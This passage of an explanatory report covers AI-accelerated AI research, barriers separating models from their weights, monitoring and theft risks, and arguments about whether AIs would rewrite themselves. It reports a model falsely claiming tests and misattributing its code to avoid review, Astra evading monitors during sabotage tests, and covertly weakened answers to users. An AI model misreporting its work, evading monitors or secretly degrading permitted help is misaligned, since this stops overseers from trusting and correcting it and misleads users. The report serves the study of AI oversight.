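The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when all stages of development are counted. With research effort still tripling, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7% per point, below their 9%. Effort may have grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

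So the calculation suggests that the loop is below the threshold, as Cunningham and colleagues conclude, but a reasonable change to one input can reverse the result. They also expect that the loop is getting stronger and don't rule out that it could cross the threshold soon.

### Two conditions instead of one

Most models of this kind treat research as a single quantity of effort. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute.

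An intelligence explosion on a fixed set of chips needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers they can run never grows.

Tadepalli combined four measurements, including the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, and estimated that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. The number of research staff grows almost as fast, about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth rate by that of the second gives 0.92/0.86, or a return of 1.07.

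Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging by how METR's test tasks vary in length, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to more compute. By these estimates, software alone shrinks the human share of the work by more than two thirds a year.

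This matters a great deal if the remaining human tasks limit research. With Tadepalli's value for how far one task can replace another, the maximum amount of research possible with unlimited AI labour rises nearly 20-fold a year, while research staff grows 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives a return of 3.45.

Both returns are above 1, so the best single guesses satisfy both conditions. The uncertainty is large, however:

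| | Best guess | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions together | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from published ranges, and warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

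The model accounts for the inference compute needed to run AI researchers, but not for a shortage of chips for experiments or training. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, such a shortage could stall research even with both returns well above 1.

This result is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, because the two cover different periods. Their 9% measures how much AI has helped so far, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli projects what happens if recent trends continue and AI does a growing share of the work. Both put the return to better software close to 1. The loop could therefore be too weak for gains to compound today and become strong enough later, without any sudden change in the rate of discovery.

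### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These calculations rely on public data, most of it from before 2026. In November 2026, METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's own records. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff had access to internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, and conducted about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The team did not test the unreleased models itself.

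METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear specifications about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later rise. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure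 near 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them.

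Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the two things that would help most in judging how strongly progress is being held back. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reads the report as finding no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but acknowledges that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public version therefore gives METR's judgement about bottlenecks but little evidence for it.

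METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR has some independence because it is funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But it depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect what they let it see in future.

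The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

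### Faster progress and compounding progress

Doubling the rate of progress probably takes far more than double the research labour, for reasons Cotra (2026) gives in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Model capability depends on algorithms and training compute. If each supplied half of the old rate of progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of chips grows no faster than before, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress requires nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that doubling the overall rate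 today would take about ten times as much labour.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The agreement with Cotra's estimate is suggestive, but people have overestimated their own speed before.

Even a tenfold gain in labour wouldn't necessarily mean the loop is above the threshold. If labour and experiments matter equally, ten times the labour multiplies research effort by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Over the 16 ECI points that Cunningham and colleagues used, that averages 7.5% per point, half of what their calculation requires. Anthropic's internal models had probably gained more than 16 points by October, which would lower the figure further. This estimate combines numbers from two separate analyses, and it is again an average,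 so the recent effect could be stronger.

METR's result doesn't show that the loop sustains itself either. Anthropic's staff and chips kept growing, and growth in those inputs can speed up even a loop below the threshold.

If the gains compound, the rate of progress should keep rising, rather than jump once, even after laboratories account for growth in their staff and chips. METR found that newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump. But Cotra argues that even staying at twice the old speed requires AI's contribution to keep growing. The published scores cover only a year of faster progress, and many of the benchmarks behind them are close to their maximum.

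### Which brakes direct weight editing would ease

None of these models includes direct weight editing, so its effect on the brakes is a matter of inference.

Editing would most clearly reduce the need for training compute. A laboratory can edit a copy of its best model and run it, which is a full-scale experiment without a training run. This would help most if Whitfill and Wu's second model is right and near-frontier experiments are the scarce resource. The saving applies only to changes that editing can make to an existing network. Editing also uses inference compute, and Astra's 20-hour search on a small model shows that this can outweigh the saving.

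It would also shorten the wait for training runs, which would speed up the loop but not change its reproduction number.

Evaluation would remain slow and compute-intensive, because an edited model needs as much testing as a trained one. If editing let a laboratory produce candidate models with very little compute, it would have more of them to test on the same chips, so the compute bottleneck would partly move from training to evaluation.

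Weight editing might allow improvements that training has missed, though it wouldn't stop ideas from running out. Some of these improvements could raise efficiency, which Tadepalli found to be the likelier weak point. Qwen3.5-27B's best edit raised efficiency slightly by helping the model finish more answers within the same token limit. But one such fix raises efficiency only once, and the return to research depends on how fast efficiency keeps growing. To push the loop over the threshold, weight editing would have to keep producing new gains after the obvious faults were fixed, and no experiment has yet shown that it can.

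## Separating a system from its weights as a barrier

A cautious developer could deny a model access to its own weights, because editing them might eventually produce continuing improvements. People have proposed versions of this for almost as long as they have discussed seed AI. But a laboratory also makes progress in ways that don't require a model to access its own weights, so how well this barrier works depends largely on what else the developer restricts.

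### Early proposals and replies

In early online discussions of seed AI, some participants asked why anyone would let an AI rewrite its own code. One wanted a hard barrier around code that the AI could never change, and thought a century or so of AIs that couldn't modify themselves would be a sensible precaution. They worried most about the rules by which an AI rewards itself, because people who alter their own reward circuits with drugs often ruin their lives.

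Others replied that nobody could say where self-modification begins. An AI that learns a fact or makes a promise behaves differently afterwards, so a strict ban would also forbid learning. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro also argued that outside restraints lead to an arms race between the restraints and the system, and that a system barred from one kind of change can get the same benefit from another, such as building an improved version of itself. He was describing a system that aims to improve itself, but the alternatives exist whatever the system's aims, because its developers want the improvements too.

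Neural networks make the dispute about definitions easier to settle. A conversation doesn't change the weights file, so a developer can state precisely what the barrier protects. Later proposals were therefore more specific. One from 2025 called for a responsible person to sign a readable statement of purpose before any change to a model's weights took effect.

### The parts of the barrier

A full barrier withholds several permissions, and a developer could adopt some without the others.

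A model without read access cannot get its weights or hidden states through its tools. Most hosted models already work this way. Without write access, no program the model controls can save changes to its weights file.

A model without either permission could still have a training program change its weights, as SEAL does. The developer would therefore also have to stop the model from starting training runs. The model could suggest a run, but a person would have to launch it.

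Human approval means people examine any changed model, whether the change came from an edit or from training, and decide whether it may start work. Secure storage means encrypting the weights and limiting which people and programs can reach them, so that no copy ends up where the other rules don't apply.

| Part of the barrier | Premise it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No read access | 2, in part | Other people or models can still study the weights |
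| No write access | 2, for direct edits | A training program can still change the weights |
| No power to start training runs | 2, for changes through training, and 5 | People can still run what the model proposes |
| Human approval before use | 5 | Research can continue up to the moment of approval |
| Secure storage | None by itself, but the other parts depend on it | Every permitted route to improvement |

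The barrier does not affect premise 1, since a model behind it is as good at designing AI as before. Premises 3 and 4 also still hold for any improvement that people let through.

A laboratory loses almost nothing today by withholding read and write access to the weights, because direct editing has so far added little that training couldn't. It would lose far more by banning agents from starting training runs, since their usefulness in research comes largely from running many experiments without waiting for anyone. A laboratory might compromise by letting agents train small models freely and requiring a person's permission for any run large enough to produce a successor. That would keep most of the benefit, but the agents could still find the methods that the large run would use.

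### Improvement through memory, data and copies

Rewriting the scaffold or keeping better notes improves a system without changing its weights. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* lists around 30 sublevels on which an AI could improve, from its hardware to its learning to its master algorithm. Returns diminish on each one, but gains on different levels could multiply. For example, if a system gained 10% on each of 30 levels, it would become about 17 times as capable. Blocking one level completely would still leave it nearly 16 times as capable. Real levels are surely unequal, and access to the weights might help with several of them, so the loss from blocking that access could be larger.

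A developer could extend the barrier to memory by wiping a model's notes after each task. This would remove a useful ability along with the risk, since an agent that forgets its failed experiments will repeat them.

Training data is harder to control because reviewers need to know what it contains before they can approve it. A billion tokens of model-written examples would be a tiny part of a 30-trillion-token training run, but one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 25 working years to read them. Reviewers would have to rely on samples or on other models, and models from the same family as the one that wrote the examples may share its faults.

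Copies present a similar problem. A model with fixed weights can divide a project among a thousand copies of itself, and the group may accomplish things that one copy couldn't. A rule about weights doesn't cover this, though a limit on computing power would.

### Building a successor instead

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, made the best-known objection in a short 2015 post. An AI that can't modify itself can create another agent and give it its resources and abilities, so preventing self-modification is not an effective safety measure by itself. The AI could also leave itself unchanged and improve the process around itself.

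Armstrong's warning about what a locked-down AI might do now describes ordinary practice at AI companies, which use each model to help prepare its successor. The only parts of the barrier that address this are the ban on starting training runs and the need for approval, and both take effect late. By the time a person decides whether to launch a run, models may have written the code, chosen the data and interpreted the experiments that justify it. To close this route completely, a company would have to stop using its models for AI research.

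A more practical difficulty is that a model may write the code that runs it. In a video that Anthropic made for investors in November 2026, transcribed by Willison (2026), the company's co-founder Tom Brown said that supporting a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. When Anthropic started using AMD chips, it gave the job to Mythos, which got Claude running on them in three days with "basically no human intervention". Claude wrote or adapted almost all of the kernels.

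A kernel reads the weights in order to multiply by them, so a kernel that a Claude model wrote handles the weights even if no Claude model has permission to open the file. This is ordinary, useful engineering, but the barrier then depends on someone checking such code before it runs with access to the weights.

That check needs reliable records. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, lists examples of the model's shortcomings as a researcher. In one, the model said it had tested some work from end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to claim that a person had written its code, to avoid a second review. These are single incidents that Anthropic caught, but they suggest that a laboratory should take its record of who wrote what from a system the model can't edit, and never from the model's own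 account.

### Theft and tampering

Everything else in the barrier depends on the weights staying where the developer put them. Someone who steals a copy can read, edit, train and run it without permission. In the same system card, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities if it tried hard, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think that such states were currently making this a priority, but a company can't promise that its barrier will hold against a state unless it can rule out such theft.

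Protecting weights from theft also requires different measures from protecting them against tampering. A large model's weights fill a huge file, so moving them out of a secure system is at least conspicuous. A harmful edit can be as short as a line of code, so a laboratory that watches only for large transfers does little to guard against unauthorised changes.

The thief might also be an AI system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the strictest published controls of this kind. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights that it saves during training, and limits access to them. It monitors all of the model's tool use with a system that alerts people who can stop the work. Before staff can use a new model, the model has to pass alignment tests, which check whether it respects the limits its developers set. OpenAI then restricts its use for a period before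 making it widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI paused any work that didn't meet these rules until it did.

Secure storage, monitoring and a human decision before use make up much of the barrier. OpenAI introduced these controls mainly because of concerns about cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. Astra had reached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, and an earlier incident involving Hugging Face had exposed weaknesses in the company's controls on training and testing.

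The same document suggests that the barrier may be weakest against the most capable models, where it matters most. OpenAI tested whether its models could break software similar to some components of its internal systems. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on one. OpenAI adds that its security doesn't rest on these components, because several further layers surround them. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes complete sabotage tasks without the internal monitors noticing. Without such instructions, it was less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions. Astra therefore seems better behaved than Sol but harder to contain if it did misbehave, and a barrier has to be designed for misbehaviour. A laboratory whose models keep getting better at breaking software would have to improve its defences at the same pace, probably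 with the help of those models.

### Buying time and keeping changes visible

An incomplete barrier can still be worth having. One participant in the early forum debates compared an AI designed to modify itself constantly to someone juggling blocks of plutonium just below critical size. An AI that could modify itself only if somebody let it was more like reactor fuel wrapped in graphite, which is still dangerous but gives people more time to react.

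Burtsev's equation shows how much a delay could slow the growth of a lead. However fast research becomes, the lead's growth rate λ can't exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay. If testing and approval together take at least three months, a lead would take at least about 11 months to double when R is 1.2, and at least three months when R is 2. With a delay of one day and R still at 2, it could double as often as once a day.

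This protection covers only the gains that must wait for approval. In the earlier invented example, scaffolds contributed 0.3 to the reproduction number after a week and successors contributed 0.9. If every successor takes at least three months, a lead can't double faster than about every eight and a half months, no matter how fast the research is. But if scaffold changes alone contributed more than 1, the loop could run away while successors were still awaiting approval.

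Separation also makes edits to the weights easier to detect. A developer can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the whole weights file, and compare it with that of the version people approved. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check would catch an edit like the one by Ling and colleagues, which altered only 16 weights and which a test of the model's behaviour might miss. A mismatch doesn't show what the edit does, but it gives the developer enough reason to stop the new version and investigate.

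Training runs are visible because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A laboratory that saves each improvement as a numbered model can examine what changed and return to an old version. If a system could edit its own weights continually, there might be no fixed version to test. Withholding write access preserves the practice of developing models in distinct versions, which makes every other check easier. This seems to be the best argument for withholding it today, when the direct gains from editing are still small.

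An approval delay adds safety only if people do something useful with the time, and a company that waits may lose ground to one that doesn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". For this reason, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. A delay shared by all the leading laboratories would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to verify that they were observing it.

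### Open-weight models

None of this applies once a developer publishes the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can let it read and write to its weights file, start training runs and run the resulting model, without anyone's approval. The experiments in which Qwen models edited themselves were possible because the researchers needed no permission from Alibaba, which made the models.

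The equipment needed is modest. Willison (2026) reported in November that Qwen 3.8 27B could interpret model weights on his laptop. At half a byte per weight, a common level of compression, a model of that size takes up about 14 gigabytes. The developer of a published model also can't recall the copies. If someone later discovers that the model is good at improving itself, every existing copy will already have that ability.

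Direct editing adds less to this problem than it might seem, because people have always been able to retrain open-weight models, and gradient training is still the stronger method for most purposes. Full access to itself also doesn't give a model the resources of a laboratory. Someone with one chip and no way to test results broadly would have a low surviving share χ, and gains in the self-editing experiments have so far leveled off. A well-funded group could do much better by adding its own chips, staff and tests to a published model.

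The only decision the developer of an open-weight model fully controls is whether to publish the weights. A developer worried about self-improvement would need to test for it before then, giving the model the tools, time and access that any user could provide later. Passing such a test would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because scaffolds improve after publication and the developer can test only with existing ones. A government could also restrict access to large amounts of computing power, which would affect anyone trying to build a successor from open weights but couldn't prevent small edits on a laptop.

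Separating hosted models from their weights would still leave published models for anyone to experiment on. This matters less the further open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. If an open-weight model ever became good enough to sustain recursive self-improvement by itself, separating other models from their weights would no longer prevent it.

### What company frameworks measure

AI companies' published frameworks define the danger by what a model can do for research or by how fast research is progressing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI self-improvement as one of three categories of severe risk, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and sets two thresholds for it. Anthropic has a threshold for automated research in important fields and currently applies its tests to AI research.

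| Threshold | What triggers it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
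| Anthropic, automated research | Models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or research automation plausibly doubles the rate of progress | Detailed logs, new security research, alignment tests and outside review |

None of these triggers refers to access to weights. A model could reach all of them without access to its own weights, and Qwen3.5-27B edited itself without reaching any of them. Measuring capability is the better choice because so many routes to improvement bypass the weights. A threshold based on access would miss most of what laboratories already do and include harmless experiments on small models.

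The companies' responses do include protecting the weights. OpenAI lists better security as the safeguard specific to self-improvement for a model at the High level. Anthropic goes further, recommending that any developer whose models pass its threshold be able to argue that neither outsiders nor employees could cause catastrophic harm through stolen or modified weights. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic also recommends that the restrictions on insiders apply even to the chief executive.

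Anthropic also plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by the company's own models. The system would let Anthropic monitor how its models help with research without requiring them to stop.

Both companies' definitions are open to dispute. Anthropic (2026) reworded its threshold in April because readers had found the language about doubling unclear. Under the new wording, if efficiency and computing power together normally make a model's effective training 9 times larger each year, doubling the rate means making it 81 times larger in a year. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet the threshold, because the model was not close to replacing the company's senior researchers and it saw no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. By autumn, METR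 thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold.

The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls the Critical threshold too permissive and impossible to measure. OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor how many months count as "several". If models improved five times as fast for several months before anyone declared a halt, they would already have made a year or more of progress at the old rate. The critique also objects to a built-in escape hatch. It proposes another capability threshold instead, which would halt development when an independent body judges that models can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a skilled person two months. This threshold would be easier to check, and models would probably reach it sooner.

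### What the law covers

OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. Both sets of requirements deal with weights as well as capability.

The Californian law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. They must also describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The European code lists self-improvement and automating AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when assessing systemic risks.

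These rules concern *unauthorised* changes, so neither text prohibits a company from deliberately letting a model edit its own weights, though the company might have to assess the risk and describe its safeguards. A legislator who wanted to separate models from their weights would have to write a new rule. A narrow ban on direct editing would be easy to state but would do little, while a broad ban would also restrict ordinary AI research.

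### Anthropic's limits on AI research by others

In 2026 Anthropic tried a different kind of separation by keeping its best public model out of other people's AI development. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it explained in a paragraph of the 319-page system card that the model would be less effective on requests aimed at developing leading language models, such as building pre-training pipelines, the infrastructure for training across many machines, or new AI chips. Users would get a deliberately weakened answer without being told, whereas for dangerous requests about biology or cybersecurity, Fable 5 openly handed over to a weaker model. Anthropic expected the restriction on AI development to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

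The company's stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. It worried about helping developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but without enforcement, the developers most willing to break those terms would benefit most.

The hidden limits drew fierce criticism, including from people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports some of the criticism. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called them appalling and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought they strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who once helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested the limits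 would also hold back research on AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said its filters were narrow and should not affect most AI research.

Anthropic apologised within two days and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now go openly to Claude Opus 4.8, or the API rejects them and gives a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation of its original choice. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, and that an invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. The company now accepted that choosing the invisible one had been "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction itself, which Willison thought it should also have dropped.

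Secrecy had a drawback that the statement didn't mention. Researchers, including those working on safety, may publish wrong results or abandon good ideas if they don't know that a tool is giving them weakened answers. Visible refusals are easier to test and evade, but they also let honest users find legitimate alternatives and complain about the filter's mistakes.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, replied with a counterproposal that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, but should let all the others use it (Fortune, 2026). Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stay where it was, and that no laboratory would gain a dangerous amount of power over the rest. Anthropic had done the opposite, since its own staff could still use the model for this research. Howard added that he did not want to slow self-improvement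 at all and would rather open it up to everyone, but he meant that a leading company that does want a slowdown should begin with itself.

He was right that the restriction applied to customers. A filter on the leading laboratory's customers does nothing to weaken a self-improvement loop inside the laboratory. But Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid speeding up less careful rivals, and a filter could help with that even while Anthropic's own research accelerated.

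But the frontier could still advance under Howard's rule. A rival could use the best model to build a better one, and the rule would then apply to the new leader while the old one resumed its research. Suppose that each improvement in the best model leads to 1.2 times as much further improvement at whichever laboratory uses it. The loop then has an R of 1.2 whether one laboratory works alone or two take turns under Howard's rule, so it is supercritical either way. It would probably run more slowly under the rule, because each round would require a public release and a rival would have to catch up. It would also be easier to watch, since every new leader's model would be in public use.

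Neither plan involves blocking a model's access to its own weights. Anthropic's examples of restricted work were all parts of ordinary training, and the experiments on direct weight editing appeared five months later. To restrict the use of a model for self-improvement, a company has to decide which research requests count as self-improvement. The same question about a bug in a training program may come from a rival laboratory, a student or the company's own agent.

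## Whether a system would choose to rewrite itself

Permission to edit its own weights matters only if a system uses it. In the self-editing experiments of 2026, researchers told the models to improve themselves. In the older threat model, a system improves itself without being told to, because doing so serves some other goal. This threat model relies on an argument about the system's motives, and people disagree about whether those motives would lead it to rewrite itself.

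### Improvement on request

A system that improves itself on request needs no motive beyond following instructions. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer describes trying a simple version of this as an ordinary user. A single prompt with almost no detail was enough to get an AI to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. When he asked it to improve the result, it tested many changes, apparently with some success. The new model was poor, as expected with so little computing power, but the AI carried out every step without hesitating over whether it should build another AI.

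What a model says about self-improvement may have little bearing on what it does. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' written rules, gives two sample answers to a question about self-improving AI. The one labelled bad expresses a wish to improve, and the one labelled good says human values and oversight should guide such work. A developer could train a model to give the good answer every time, and the model might still speed up a training program whenever an engineer asked.

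### Omohundro's argument

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) gives the standard reason to expect a system to improve itself without being asked. It argues that any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal has reason to improve itself, because better abilities help with almost any goal. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a lecture on the same paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which would play better in every later game if it learned to learn faster.

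This reason is stronger the further ahead the goal reaches. Suppose the robot wins 100 games a day and could stop for a day to make changes that raise this to 110. It would make up the lost games after ten more days and gain from then on. If its owner will switch it off in a week, the changes aren't worth making. An AI agent with a two-hour task usually has too little time to benefit from such changes, while one that runs a business for years has enough.

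Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, repeats his conclusion that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, and adds that people might not like the changes an AI prefers.

### Keeping the same goals

Self-improvement is also risky for the system because a change might alter its goals, which could be worse by its present goals than not improving at all. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books and, after a bad modification, sets out to burn them. He therefore expected systems to study themselves closely before making changes, state their goals explicitly and protect them. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark compared the choice to getting a brain implant. Few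 people would accept one that raised their IQ if they knew it would also make them want to kill their loved ones.

Omohundro noted three exceptional cases in which a system might change its own goals. It could have an odd goal about its own stored goals, which it achieves by changing them. A system short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expects to use. And a system in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and show it to its opponent to make its threats believable. The third case seems most likely to matter, since AI systems may have to bargain with one another.

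Having a reason to preserve goals doesn't guarantee success. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, begin with an earlier proof that self-modification is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current goals. They then let the agent make small errors. It can earn up to 1 unit of value per step and discounts the future, so that each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by γ (gamma), a number below 1. If its choices may fall short of the best one by up to ε (epsilon), the most it can lose by step t, measured from that step onwards, is

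min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and an error ε = 0.01, the most value the agent could ever earn from a given step onward is 10 units. The possible loss is 0.08 units at step 21 and the full 10 by step 67. A distant disaster counts for little after discounting, so an agent that tolerates small errors can accept a change now that ruins it later. An agent that always chooses perfectly but has goals that are wrong by the same amount can never lose more than 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 units, however long it runs.

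These worst cases assume that an agent can change anything about itself and that nobody corrects it. They still matter for Omohundro's argument, because real systems choose imperfectly. For example, one of the smaller Qwen models submitted an edit that wiped out its ability to do maths.

### Salib's argument for holding back

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that this danger should often stop a system from improving itself. He says the usual reasons for people to fear advanced AI also give an AI reason to fear a more capable version of itself. He uses words like "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

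1. A more capable system can have different goals from its maker, because ability doesn't determine goals.
2. Whatever those goals are, it has reason to gather resources and remove obstacles, and its weaker original may be an obstacle.
3. Giving a more capable system the goals one wants is hard, for an AI as much as for people.
4. A system that recognises this danger, and cannot yet align an improved version with its own goals, therefore has reason not to create one.

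The third step would be weak if an AI could just copy its goals into the new version, but Salib gives two reasons why this may fail. First, a copy with the same goal can be a competitor. If an AI's goal is to maximise the paper clips that it makes itself, the copy would compete with it for steel. Second, training can give a system a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. Suppose an AI was rewarded for making paper clips but learned to value bending metal. It trains an improved version with the same reward, and that version discovers that casting clips is more efficient. The new system makes more paper clips, but it fails by the original's goal because casting doesn't bend metal. To pass on its actual goal, the original would have to find that goal among billions of weights, which people can't do reliably either.

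Whether a system holds back also depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself and aligning the improved version. Salib thinks they will probably arrive in that order, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could decide.

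Progress hasn't levelled off, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is speeding it up. This is only partial evidence against Salib, because people decided to continue and the models did as they were asked. A more basic problem is that improvement doesn't require the understanding he assumes. The smallest Qwen model improved a lot through edits it couldn't explain, because a separate program kept the ones that worked. Salib acknowledges that people could use unaware, tool-like systems to improve AI and calls this a serious danger, but he doesn't count it as self-improvement.

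The pause would also stop protecting people once an AI learned to align its successors with itself. If its goals were bad for people, it would then resume self-improvement with those goals intact.

### Improvements with little risk to goals

Salib's argument covers only changes that might alter a system's goals. A system could instead improve by running on faster chips, keeping better notes or using a better calculator. Salib agrees that faster hardware is fairly low-risk, but replies that it might require a chip factory, which people would notice, and that a huge increase in speed could itself change a system's priorities. However, a system can also gain computing power through software, as when Mythos adapted Claude to AMD's chips, without any intended change to its goals.

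A system could also make copies of itself. Salib warns that copies may compete with one another, and that a large group can behave in ways none of its members intended, as corporations do. A system could reduce both risks by deleting each copy when its task is finished. In passages collected in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional AI, Sable, makes specialised versions of itself, including one for biomedicine, that are "lobotomized so as to follow orders". The story shows how a system might gain abilities without creating a rival, though it isn't evidence that this would work.

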